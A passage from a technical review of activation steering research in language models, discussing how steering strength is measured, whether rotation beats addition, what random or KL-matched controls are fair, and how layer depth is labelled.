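The unit makes even that step hard to interpret. Ali and colleagues scaled the vector at each layer to the average norm of the differences between paired examples, so one unit is the size of a typical difference within that model. As Raj notes, comparing coefficients across models also requires the residual norm, which Ali and colleagues do not report. They say they add the vector just before a normalisation step to preserve the residual norm. But Llama 2 normalises only the copy that each layer reads, so the vector still changes the norm of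 the residual stream.

Their explanation is that larger models "drown out" the vector with more computation after the intervention. The same decline would appear if the vector were shorter relative to the residual stream in the 13B model. If the ratio of vector norm to stream norm were 0.27 at 7B and 0.12 at 13B, the extremes of the Qwen3 range, the intervention at 13B would be less than half as large relative to the stream. Comparing the two norms at each model's best layer would show whether this happened.

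The score may also contribute. Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with a coefficient of +1 and 0.56 with −1. Steering towards refusal could have added at most 0.22. On a log-odds scale, which has no ceiling, the two changes are about +0.55 and −1.0, so the imbalance shrinks from nearly threefold to about twofold. A larger model that refuses more often before steering has less room to gain in probability, whatever the unit of the steering coefficient.

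*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025), a slightly earlier study that Ali also co-authored, steered Llama 3 8B and 70B with coefficients from −10 to +10 and averaged the results over several behaviours. Positive steering helped up to a coefficient of about 2 in the 8B model and about 6 in the 70B model. Hao and colleagues describe the 70B curve as a horizontally stretched version of the 8B curve, with the same peak. A researcher who tested both models only at a coefficient of 1 would therefore find the 70B model harder to steer, even though the two would come out equal if the coefficient were tuned for each.

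The curve would stretch this way if the vector were about one third as long relative to the stream in the 70B model. Hao and colleagues instead attribute the stretch to larger models having more robust representations. One of their results fits neither explanation, because a weaker intervention or a more robust model should have meant less damage at 70B. At a coefficient of 2, vectors built from 89 examples lowered the 70B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 8.4%, while the 8B model's score rose by 3.7%.

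Evidence from models of similar size suggests that the useful coefficient tends to rise with the activation norm. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that Llama-8B needed much smaller coefficients than Qwen-7B, whose activations generally have larger norms, and that the best coefficient rose with depth in both models, as the norm did. Residual-relative units would remove much of that difference.

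The choice of units can also create an apparent difference. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) steered a network at two sites with very different activation norms, setting the strength at each site relative to the norm there. The sites seemed to tolerate different ranges of strength, but this difference disappeared when the added vectors had the same absolute length.

Results still conflict among studies that compare model sizes. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a 7B OLMo model gave significantly better results than a 32B one in 8 of 16 combinations of dataset and method, and significantly worse results in 2. The paper's score combines steering success with the coherence and diversity of the text, so it measures something different from the refusal rate in Llama 2 or the log-probabilities in Qwen3.

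### A coefficient grid that broke down at one layer

A fixed range of coefficients can cause a similar problem within a single model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before running any interventions, how hard an SAE feature would be to steer. They measured difficulty as the smallest coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points, and tried the same eight coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, at every layer. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, features whose directions lay close to many others needed smaller coefficients (rank correlation −0.51). At layer 24, the model's output degenerated over much of the coefficient range, and the correlation fell to −0.13, indistinguishable from zero.

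Khan and colleagues attribute the result at layer 24 to their grid of coefficients. They put the norm of the residual stream at about 188 at layer 24 and about 75 at layer 22, and argue that the same coefficients therefore applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24. They did not rerun the layer with rescaled coefficients, and their formula, h′ = h + αv, does not support the explanation as written because it does not include the norm. If v has length one, a coefficient of 20 adds a vector of length 20 at both layers. That is 27% of the stream's norm at layer 22 and 11% at layer 24, so the larger norm would weaken the intervention.

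Perhaps the code multiplied the coefficient by the norm and the formula omits this. The added vector would then be 2.5 times as long at layer 24, but the stream would be too, so the relative strength would be the same at both layers. Under either reading, the intervention is no stronger relative to the stream at layer 24. The figure of 188 is also surprising, because it implies that the stream grew 2.5-fold in two layers, while Gupta and Shenk found that the stream in Gemma2-2B grew about fivefold from the first layer to the last.

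The cause matters because Khan and colleagues treat the failure at layer 24 as part of a depth boundary, beyond which geometry stops predicting the cost of steering. Their other example is layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, where no coefficient on the grid brought 46% of the features to the threshold. A grid scaled to each layer's norm would show whether the boundary remains.

Khan and colleagues also use the same grid to argue that the 9B model is dramatically more steerable than the 2B model. At layer 20, only 3% of the features in the 9B model failed to reach the threshold, against 12% in the 2B model. But the features that did reach it needed a higher average coefficient in the 9B model, 4.25 against 3.39. Layer 20 is also about halfway through the 9B model but more than three quarters of the way through the 2B model. Without the residual norms at those two layers, a reader cannot tell which model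 needed the stronger intervention.

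## Does adding a vector change an activation's direction, its length or both?

Adding a steering vector turns the activation towards the steering direction and usually makes it longer too. Relative strength measures the size of the added vector but doesn't separate these two effects. Some researchers consider the change in length harmful, so they rotate the activation instead, keeping its length fixed. This makes their results hard to compare with those of additive methods.

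### One coefficient, two effects

The cosine between an activation and a direction is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In the simplest case, the activation h starts at a right angle to the steering direction and the added vector is k times as long as h. The two vectors form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the steered activation is the long side:

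new length / old length = √(1 + k²),

new cosine = k / √(1 + k²).

| Relative strength k | Turn | New cosine | New length / old length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.10 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 63° | 0.89 | 2.24 |

Weak steering changes almost only the activation's direction, but as steering gets stronger, it mostly adds length. Increasing k from 1 to 2 turns the activation by only another 18° but adds 82% of its original length.

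Few activations start at exactly a right angle. For a starting cosine c, the formulas become

new length / old length = √(1 + 2kc + k²),

new cosine = (c + k) / √(1 + 2kc + k²).

At k = 0.5, an activation whose cosine with the added vector starts at −0.3 ends at 0.21 and becomes 3% shorter, while one that starts at +0.3 ends at 0.64 and becomes 24% longer. The starting angle also depends on what the text is about. Vu and Nguyen (2025) found in *Angular Steering* that harmful and harmless requests produce activations that lean opposite ways along the refusal direction. The same coefficient therefore leaves their activations at different angles and changes their lengths by different amounts.

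### Why the new length can matter

The next layer normalises away any extra length, and if the researcher steers just before the model's final normalisation, the activation's length has no effect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) says the added vector's magnitude there only sets the mixing ratio between the old activation and the vector. The steering effect levelled off at a coefficient of 1,500, which made the vector about as long as the activation.

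Later layers also add their outputs to the stream, and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) points out that the relative impact of those outputs depends on the stream's norm. An output of length 20 is 20% as long as a stream of length 100, but only about 9% as long if steering has stretched that stream to 224.

Rotation avoids this dilution but shrinks the rest of the activation. If h starts at right angles to the steering direction, rotating it to a cosine of 0.71 with that direction at constant length shrinks its perpendicular component to 71% of h's original length. That component carries most of what the model has computed about the text at that position, and addition leaves it intact.

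### The case for rotation

Vu and Nguyen argue from normalisation that direction, not magnitude, represents features. If the norm stays fixed, adding a vector in effect rotates the activation by less than 180° in the plane containing the activation and the steering direction, and removing the direction rotates the activation to 90° from that direction. Their method instead uses the same plane for every token and rotates the normalised copies that attention and MLP blocks take as input. It therefore preserves the length of those copies and affects the residual stream only through the blocks' outputs.

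*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotates the activation in the residual stream directly towards the steering direction. A gate sets how far each token's activation turns and leaves those that already point the right way unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method raised the average of three multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA from 38.2 to 53.2, while CAA reached 40.5. The improvement is large, but keeping the norm may not explain all of it, because the methods also differ in the gate and in how they distribute the turn over tokens.

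*Selective Steering* claims that Angular Steering produces incoherent text because its formula doesn't preserve the norm. As proof, it shows that steering to an angle of 0° can change an activation, and infers that the activation's length must have changed. But a vector can change direction and keep its length. If the part of an activation in the steering plane is (3, 4), the formula turns it into (5, 0), and both have length 5. *Selective Steering* did obtain more coherent text and stronger control over refusal, but its method rotates activations *by* a given angle instead of *to* one, and steers only selected layers. Either difference could explain the improvement, but norm preservation can't, because both formulas preserve the norm.

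### Six methods that separate angle from length

Aparin and Gaintseva set out to vary the two effects independently. They call the cosine between the activation and the steering direction the concept score, and compare six operations:

| Method | What it does to each token | Length | Final cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | adds the same vector | changes | varies |
| CAA-r | adds the same vector, then restores the length | kept | varies |
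| CAA-m | adds as much of the vector as the token needs to reach a target cosine | changes | same for all |
| Spherical (S) | turns the activation to a target cosine | kept | same for all |
| Additive Spherical (AS) | turns the activation by the same angle | kept | varies |
| Spherical with norm scaling (SN) | turns the activation to a target cosine, then multiplies its length by β | scaled by β | same for all |

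For an activation of norm r and starting cosine c, CAA-m reaches the target cosine γ with the coefficient

α = r · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c).

With r = 100 and a target of 0.5, a token that starts at −0.3 needs a coefficient of 85, one that starts at 0 needs 58, and one that starts at +0.3 needs 25. CAA-m and S then give the token the same direction, so any difference between their results comes from length. The same holds for CAA and CAA-r at equal coefficients.

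Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets: TruthfulQA, two sets of texts labelled for sentiment and one for toxicity. They built each steering direction from 256 contrasting pairs and steered every token at 75% of the model's depth, with target cosines of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. CAA, CAA-r and AS cannot fix the cosine of each token, so for these methods they searched for the strength that gave the target cosine on average.

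### Direction carries the concept

They first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the concept from an activation. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling the activations to length one changed probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes given only the norm scored between 45% and 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This held even in Gemma, where norms vary widely from prompt to prompt. You et al. found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the average norms for true and false answers differed by less than 1% at every layer.

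These results support the premise behind rotation, at least for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They don't show whether the norm can be ignored or must be preserved, because it could carry no information about a concept and still affect how well the model works.

### What a longer activation changes

To test that, Aparin and Gaintseva held the angle fixed and varied only the length. They measured damage as the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text divided by the unsteered model's. A ratio of 2 means that steering halved the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the actual next tokens.

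| Target cosine | Perplexity ratio, length kept | Perplexity ratio, length × 1.2 | Task score change, length kept | Task score change, length × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

The last two columns are in percentage points. Length matters most at strengths too high to be useful. At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, the paper's headline result. But the model still gave the next token about 1/84 of its former probability, and the gain on the task was smaller than at a cosine of 0.5. At the two lower targets, where perplexity less than doubled, the extra length changed it by under 2%.

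Comparing CAA-m with S gave the same pattern. They caused similar damage at low targets, but at high targets CAA-m had much lower perplexity and preserved more of the model's MMLU accuracy. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm limits how much a token can represent, so a strong concept at fixed length leaves less room for the context. The geometry is consistent with this. If a token starts at a right angle to the concept vector, rotating it to a target of 0.7 shrinks the part of the activation perpendicular to that vector to 71% of its original length. Scaling the result by 1.2 brings that part back to 86%, while CAA-m leaves it at 100%.

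The other matched pair, CAA and CAA-r, is harder to explain this way. These two methods also differ only in length, but their perplexity and task scores in the paper were close at every strength. If extra length protects the model under strong steering, CAA should have scored clearly better. In a blog post about the paper, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) say that restoring the length did worsen the quality of CAA's text, which conflicts with the paper's account.

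AS did much more damage than CAA-r at high strengths, although both keep the norm. The paper attributes this to how each method distributes the rotation across tokens. The first token's very large norm may be part of the reason, though the paper does not test this. Adding a vector of length 100 at a right angle turns an activation of norm 100 by 45°, but one of norm 3,000 by only 2°. AS turns both by the same angle, so it disturbs the first token far more than CAA-r does.

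### Are norm-preserving methods better?

Preserving the norm is not enough to keep a model usable. S and AS both preserve it exactly, yet they did the most damage at high strengths. Similarly, in You et al.'s own experiments, increasing the rotation in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B raised the share of truthful answers from 38% to 97% but reduced the share of informative ones from 96% to 12%.

Rotation also does not always steer better than addition. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports that Angular Steering scored 18.1 out of 100 for expressing emotions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 58.6 for CAA and 16.5 without steering. The gap between the two methods was as wide in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. One likely reason is that only a small part of each activation lies in the fixed plane where Angular Steering applies its rotation.

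The case for rotation is stronger at moderate strengths. S achieved the highest task score at a cosine of 0.5, and the blog post reports that it beat CAA-m on the steering tasks at small cosines. In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a spherical update defended better against harmful prompts than a matched additive one. Restoring the norm may therefore help in some settings, but the evidence does not support a general rule. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* justifies restoring the norm by noting that norms vary little within a layer. That observation is about ordinary activations and does not establish what length suits an activation that steering has turned far from its usual direction.

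Aparin and Gaintseva's study covers only one depth, one way of building the steering vector, and one random seed with two splits of the data. The largest length factor tested, 1.2, was the best value in every run at a cosine of 0.7, so the optimum may be higher. The paper also reports its results out of 70 runs, but seven models, four datasets and two splits make 56.

### What "same strength" can mean

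*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures an intervention by ||h′ − h|| / ||h||, the distance it moves the activation relative to the activation's length. For an addition, this is the relative strength. An addition and a rotation that move the activation the same distance turn it by different angles. If the activation starts at a right angle to the vector, an addition has to move it by 0.50, 1.00 or 2.00 times its length to reach cosines of 0.45, 0.71 or 0.89, while a rotation has to move it by 0.46, 0.77 or 1.05 times its length. The gap is small for weak steering but nearly twofold at the highest cosine. A comparison at equal distance therefore gives the rotation a larger turn, which alone may make it appear more effective.

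You et al. matched the methods in a third way, by the drop in effective rank, a measure of how many directions a set of activations spreads over. At a drop of about 50, rotation gave multiple-choice accuracy 8–10% higher than addition. This comparison shows how much benefit each method gives for a given loss of variety in the activations. It can't show whether keeping the norm constant caused rotation's advantage, because the two methods may have turned the activations by different angles.

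To test whether keeping an activation's length helps, a researcher has to give each token the same final direction under both methods, as CAA-m and S do. Matching only the average cosine is a weaker control, because two tokens with cosines of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same average as two at 0.5, even though the model receives quite different activations.

Two steered activations can have the same length and the same cosine with the steering direction but still affect the model's output differently. Aparin and Gaintseva took activations steered by S and rotated the component perpendicular to the steering direction by 0.2 radians, about 11°. The concept score and the norm stayed exactly the same, but perplexity rose by 22–23%. "Same strength" can therefore mean equal distance, equal angle or equal damage, and a claim that rotation beats addition holds only for whichever of these the paper matched.

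## What is a fair control for an intervention of a given size?

Steering can change a model's behaviour because the vector represents the intended concept, or because any change of that size would disturb the model. To tell these apart, researchers add a control vector unrelated to the concept, usually a random direction with the same norm as the steering vector. But models are more sensitive to some directions than to others, so vectors of equal norm can disturb a model by different amounts. An apparent defect in sparse autoencoders, reported in 2024, came largely from this mismatch. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead gave every control the same effect on unrelated text. Its steering vector easily beat random directions but not controls built from the steering vector's own data.

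### The usual control

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses a typical random-vector control. It drew five vectors from a Gaussian distribution, gave each the norm of the CAA vector and subtracted each one's effect from that of CAA. Such vectors are isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely, so in a space with thousands of dimensions each is almost at right angles to any given vector. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between a control vector and the steering vector typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the control has almost no component along the steering vector.

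A random direction of equal norm can still change the behaviour under study. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered OLMo, an open model, toward and away from a story category labelled SOCIAL, and used a single random direction as the control. At a strength of 16, the random direction lowered the SOCIAL measure by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with this control, positive steering gained 23.7 points and negative steering lost 17.8, so positive steering looks stronger. Compared with no steering, these figures work out to a gain of 17.1 and a loss of 24.4, so negative steering looks stronger. Using more random directions would average out the quirks of any single one, but would not show whether equal norm is the right way to match a control to the intervention.

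### Equal length, unequal disturbance

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations towards many directions while keeping their norm constant. They found that the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive, measured by KL divergence. They had planned to use one response threshold for all directions, but some directions never reached it and others crossed it at very small angles.

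Such differences can arise if much of the space has little effect on later layers. Suppose the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions and later layers read only 100 of them. An isotropic control vector of norm 10 spreads its squared length of 100 evenly across all 1,000, so only about 10 falls in the 100 that are read, giving an effective norm of about 3.2. A steering vector of norm 10, computed from the model's own activations, might lie entirely within those 100 dimensions. The control would then have less than a third of the steering vector's effective norm, even though their total norms are equal.

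### The puzzle of SAE errors

An SAE's reconstruction of an activation x never matches x exactly. To measure how much the error matters, Wes Gurnee ran GPT-2 small with the reconstruction in place of x in March 2024, and compared the result with replacing x by a random point at the same distance from x. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the next-token predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence. The reconstructions were shorter than the originals, but shortening x without changing its direction had almost no effect, so the difference must have come from the direction of the error.

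Gurnee called these SAE errors pathological. If the errors lie in the directions the model relies on, training SAEs to make smaller errors might not make them more faithful. Gurnee also listed a less worrying explanation, that isotropic noise was a poor baseline because real activations are not isotropic.

In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* that GPT-2 was indeed much less sensitive to isotropic directions. They instead drew random points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, where the covariance describes how much activations vary in each direction. If activations have a variance of 99 along one axis and 1 along another, the difference between two points drawn with that covariance has, on average, 99% of its squared length along the first axis, compared with 50% for an isotropic vector.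 Covariance-matched noise therefore lies mostly along the directions in which activations ordinarily differ.

Even against this stronger baseline, pushing an activation towards another real activation seemed to change the output sooner than pushing it towards a random point. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found the same over 1,000 prompts. The model's response rose most steeply at an average push of 20.6 towards real activations, compared with 26.2 towards random points.

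Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then identified a flaw in this design. The direction from x to a target t is t − x, so a push along it also subtracts part of x. They proposed instead using the difference between two points unrelated to x, which they called a mixture. In the table, r is a real activation from another text, and c is a random point drawn with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Each direction is scaled to the required length before use.

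| Baseline | Direction | Contains −x? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | random vector | no |
| Covariance-matched difference | c₁ − x | yes |
| Real difference | r₁ − x | yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | c₁ − c₂ | no |
| Real mixture | r₁ − r₂ | no |

Lee and Heimersheim compared the baselines at layer 6 of GPT-2 small on about two million tokens. Directions that contained −x changed the output more than the corresponding mixtures. The two mixtures had almost the same effect, so the apparent advantage of real activations largely disappeared. Both differences contain −x, so it is still unclear why it should have favoured real targets over random ones. Heimersheim later added a note to the July report expressing less confidence in that result.

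Using the mixtures as baselines also resolved most of the SAE puzzle. At layer 6, a covariance-matched mixture of the same length as the SAE error changed the predictions nearly as much. At other layers, the mixtures generally matched the SAE error's effect better than isotropic noise did, but the remaining gap varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain these differences.

The choice of baseline also affected the conclusions about individual SAE features. Pushing along a feature's direction always changed the output more than an isotropic push of equal length. Whether it also changed the output more than a covariance-matched mixture depended on the type of SAE and on how many features the SAE used at once. A paper with only isotropic controls could have concluded that the model is unusually sensitive to all of these features.

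In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write that the effect disappears with the new baseline, but this summary omits the differences between layers. In their own experiment on Gemma 2 9B, they split the SAE error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. Both parts raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither was unusually harmful for its size. However, the experiment had no random control, so it cannot explain why the gap varied by layer in GPT-2.

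Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since adapted the real mixture to steering by averaging 30 differences between randomly paired activations. This control reflects the covariance of the activations and differs from a contrastive vector only in that its pairs share no concept. It is a better control than isotropic noise for contrastive steering vectors, but it still does not guarantee equal disturbance.

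### Matching by KL divergence

Luo and colleagues match the disturbance directly. They measure it by off-target KL, written κ, which is the average KL divergence between the unsteered and steered predictions on neutral prompts. Without steering κ is zero, its lowest possible value, and close to a minimum a smooth function grows with the square of the distance. For a vector v with coefficient c,

κ ≈ ½ · c² · vᵀFv.

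F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly small changes to the activation alter the predicted probabilities. The product vᵀFv measures the model's sensitivity along v, and it can differ between vectors with the same norm.

Suppose two vectors of length one have sensitivities of 0.02 and 0.0002. With a coefficient of 3, both additions have length 3, but κ is 0.09 for the first vector and 0.0009 for the second. To reach a κ of 0.1, the first needs a coefficient of 3.2 and the second needs 32.

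A small push changes a behaviour score s by about c · vᵀ∇s, where the gradient ∇s points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Solving the first formula for c and inserting it here gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv).

At equal κ, the score therefore measures how much each vector changes the behaviour for a given disturbance of unrelated text. Suppose both vectors in the example raise the score by 0.5 per unit of length. They tie at equal norm, but at a κ of 0.1 the sensitive vector raises the score by 1.6 and the insensitive one by 16, provided the approximation holds for such a long vector. Norm matching and KL matching can thus rank the same two vectors differently, because norm matching compares their effects at a given length rather than at a given disturbance.

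### How one steering vector fared against 960 controls

Luo and colleagues applied this method to Qwen3-14B. To stop the model from agreeing with users who are wrong, they built a CAA vector at layer 28 from 128 pairs of answers. For this vector and each control, they searched for a coefficient that gave a κ between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens of text. They used only neutral prompts in the search, so they could not favour coefficients that happened to improve the behaviour.

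They generated 320 controls of each of three kinds:

- isotropic directions;
- random directions within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA);
- sign-randomised directions, which average the same 128 differences as the steering vector after a coin flip decides whether to reverse each one.

The steering vector raised the average logit difference in favour of the desired answer by 4.23.

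| Control | 95th percentile of effect | Controls above 4.23 | Adjusted p-value | Spread of cosine with the steering vector | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0.34 | 8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 0.58 | 25% |

The spread is the standard deviation. Luo and colleagues had set the p-value limit at 0.01 in advance. By that limit, the vector passed against isotropic and PCA directions but failed against sign-randomised ones. It failed narrowly, because four sign-randomised controls were stronger than the vector and it would have passed if only two had been. They also required the vector to beat the controls on the questions where the vector did worst. It failed this test against all three kinds of control, but they did not know how likely the test was to detect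 a real effect.

The isotropic controls had an average effect of 1.12, about 26% of the steering vector's. The formula for Δs predicts an average of zero, because a random direction is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Disturbing this model at random therefore seems to push it somewhat towards the desired answer, and a paper without controls would include that in the steering effect. But reversing the steering vector changed the score by −3.90, which a general effect of disturbance would not explain.

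### Why the sign-randomised controls did so well

Choosing the signs of the differences by coin flip doesn't necessarily remove the concept from the vector. The flips make the average of the differences much shorter, but the search for the right κ then lengthens it again, and its direction can still resemble that of the steering vector. In the extreme case where all 128 pairs have the same difference, the average points along the steering vector or directly opposite to it, unless the signs cancel exactly. Rescaling then recovers the steering vector or its negative.

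In practice, pair differences point only partly in the same direction. Suppose each has length 5, with a component of 3 along the steering vector and a component of 4 at right angles to it, in a direction that varies from pair to pair. After random sign flips, the average of 100 pairs typically has a component of 3/√100 = 0.3 along the steering vector and a total length of about 5/√100 = 0.5. The cosine between this average and the steering vector therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.6. Using 10,000 pairs shrinks the two lengths to 0.03 and 0.05 but leaves their ratio the same, so collecting more data doesn't bring the cosine closer to zero.

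Luo and colleagues call this ratio A:

A = typical component of a pair difference along the steering vector / typical length of a pair difference,

where "typical" means the root mean square. For their vector, A was 0.606, close to the measured spread of 0.577. In 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all from two related series of Qwen models, the simulated spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it with an average error of 0.075.

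The four controls that beat the steering vector were similar to it, with cosines of 0.80 to 0.93. The statistical test has trouble distinguishing the steering vector from directions that resemble it, so failing against these controls is weak evidence that the vector lacks the concept. Luo and colleagues keep the failed result because resemblance alone does not invalidate the test. The test is valid if each pair would be equally likely to point either way when the concept has no real effect.

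Grouping all 960 controls by their cosine with the steering vector shows how little resemblance is enough:

| Average cosine | −0.88 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 1.00 (steering vector) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | −3.40 | 1.23 | 3.07 | 3.84 | 4.13 | 4.23 |

Directions about 73° away from the steering vector achieved 73% of its effect. Beating isotropic controls shows only that the steering vector works better than directions almost at right angles to it, not that it is the one direction that controls the behaviour.

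KL matching may account for part of this pattern. Suppose a control has a cosine of 0.30 with the steering vector, and the rest of the control hardly affects the model's predictions. When the control has the same norm as the steering vector, its component along the steering vector is 30% as long as the steering vector, and its κ is about 9% as large. The search then makes the control 3.3 times as long, which restores that component to full length. With norm matching, the same control would achieve only about 30% of the effect. Comparing the lengths of the added vectors would show how much this contributed. The groups also mix different kinds of controls, and all of them come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

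Luo and colleagues also checked whether any vector could pass all their tests. Vectors that made the model continue English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. But their sign-randomised controls were probably easier to beat than controls with signs chosen by independent coin flips, because exactly half of the signs in every block of 16 pairs were negative. In the example above, where every difference has the same component of 3 along the steering vector, balanced signs would cancel that component completely. The results therefore do not show that the French vectors would have beaten controls with independent signs. Balanced signs may also be a simple way to build a control that resembles the steering vector less, though Luo and colleagues did not measure the resemblance for this design.

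### Objections to KL matching

Two vectors matched at a κ of 0.1 on one set of texts can have very different values on another, because the Fisher information is averaged over the texts used to measure κ. For example, a vector that barely changes predictions on encyclopedia articles may change them greatly in a conversation.

The number of tokens measured also matters, because a vector may leave the next token almost unchanged and still alter the sentences that follow. Luo and colleagues measured κ over 16 tokens, whereas Raj matched controls on the next token alone, so "KL-matched" means different things in the two papers.

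A κ of 0.1 can also reflect quite different changes in two models. If a model is choosing between two tokens, a KL divergence of 0.1 could mean that the probability of one falls from 50% to 29%, as it might in a model that is usually unsure, or from 99% to 87%, as it might in one that is usually confident. KL matching is therefore suited to comparing vectors within a model, but not to comparing the strength of interventions between models.

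Even within one model, a match at one strength may not hold at another. The formula for κ assumes a quadratic response. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by blending pairs of directions and measuring how far they had to push before the model's later activations responded. With a quadratic response, an even blend of two equally sensitive directions needs the same push as either one alone. Random and random-difference directions came close to this, but for contrastive directions, the kind researchers use for steering, the fitted curves imply that the blend needs a slightly longer push, by about 6%.

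Larger departures from the formula are likely over a wide range of strengths. Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2's predictions barely changed until they had rotated an activation by about 40°, after which the KL divergence rose quickly. Luo and colleagues measure κ for every vector instead of relying on the formula, so their match is sound at a κ of 0.1. They do not extend it to other strengths, and describe matched KL as "an operating point rather than a dose".

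### Choosing a control for a claim

No single control is fair for every claim. Norm-matched isotropic directions are enough if a paper claims only that its vector has a larger effect than any vector of the same length. If it claims that the effect comes from the concept, and not just from the vector lying along directions in which activations usually vary, it needs a covariance-matched or random-difference control. KL matching addresses the possibility that the steering vector merely disrupts the model more than the controls do. A researcher can combine KL matching with a random-difference control by matching the κ of the random-difference directions to that of the steering vector.

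All of these controls can miss a flaw in the data used to make the vector. In Luo and colleagues' pairs, the desired answer always began with "No" and the other answer with "Yes", so a vector that only made the model say "No" could beat every random direction at any matched strength. To check for this kind of problem, they wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using two scores for each model. Steering improved all four scores on the prompts where the user was wrong, but lowered three of them on the prompts where the user was right. In those three cases, the vector may have made the model contradict users whether or not they were wrong.

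## How do layer depth and token position change the result?

A vector with a given direction and relative strength can steer a model well at one layer and hardly at all a few layers later. Its effect also depends on which tokens a researcher adds it to, and its direction depends on which tokens the researcher extracted it from. Researchers label and search layers and token positions in different ways, so two studies of the same model can report different best layers.

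### One place, several names

Raj counts layers from zero, takes the residual stream after each layer and defines fractional depth as ℓ/(L − 1), where ℓ is the layer's index and L is the number of layers. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts from 1 to L. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) divides the index by the number of hidden states the model returns. Common software returns one more hidden state than there are layers, because it includes the token vectors that enter the first layer. A researcher can also label a point in the residual stream by the layer that reads it next.

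The point just after the fourteenth layer of a 32-layer model can therefore have any of these labels:

| Convention | Layer | Fractional depth |
|---|---|---|
| Count from zero, divide by L − 1 | 13 | 0.42 |
| Count from zero, divide by L | 13 | 0.41 |
| Count from one, divide by L | 14 | 0.44 |
| Position in the list of hidden states, divide by L + 1 | 14 | 0.42 |
| Count from zero, name the layer that reads the stream | 14 | 0.45 (dividing by L − 1) |

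The fractions are close, but the same percentage can mean different layers. Aparin and Gaintseva steered at "75% depth", which was layer 24 in Llama-3.1-8B. Raj's formula puts 75% at layer 23. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers, Aparin and Gaintseva's layer 12 would be at 80% by Raj's formula.

A difference of one layer can matter. Panickssery and colleagues plotted Llama 2 7B Chat's activations on refusal questions and found that refusing and complying answers separated visibly at layer 10 but not at layer 9. Raj measured how much steering one behaviour affected another and found that the effect peaked at a relative depth of 0.42. It was less than half as large at 0.33 and 0.50, which are about three layers away in a 32-layer model.

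Some papers also use an SAE from one layer and steer at another. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used an SAE from layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B (62.5% depth) but steered at layer 33 (41.3%).

### Searching for a layer at one strength

To find the best layer for CAA, Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two Llama 2 Chat models with multipliers of +1 and −1. The effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. They then varied the multiplier at the chosen layer. They acknowledged that the search could have favoured the wrong layer because they did not normalise vectors across layers.

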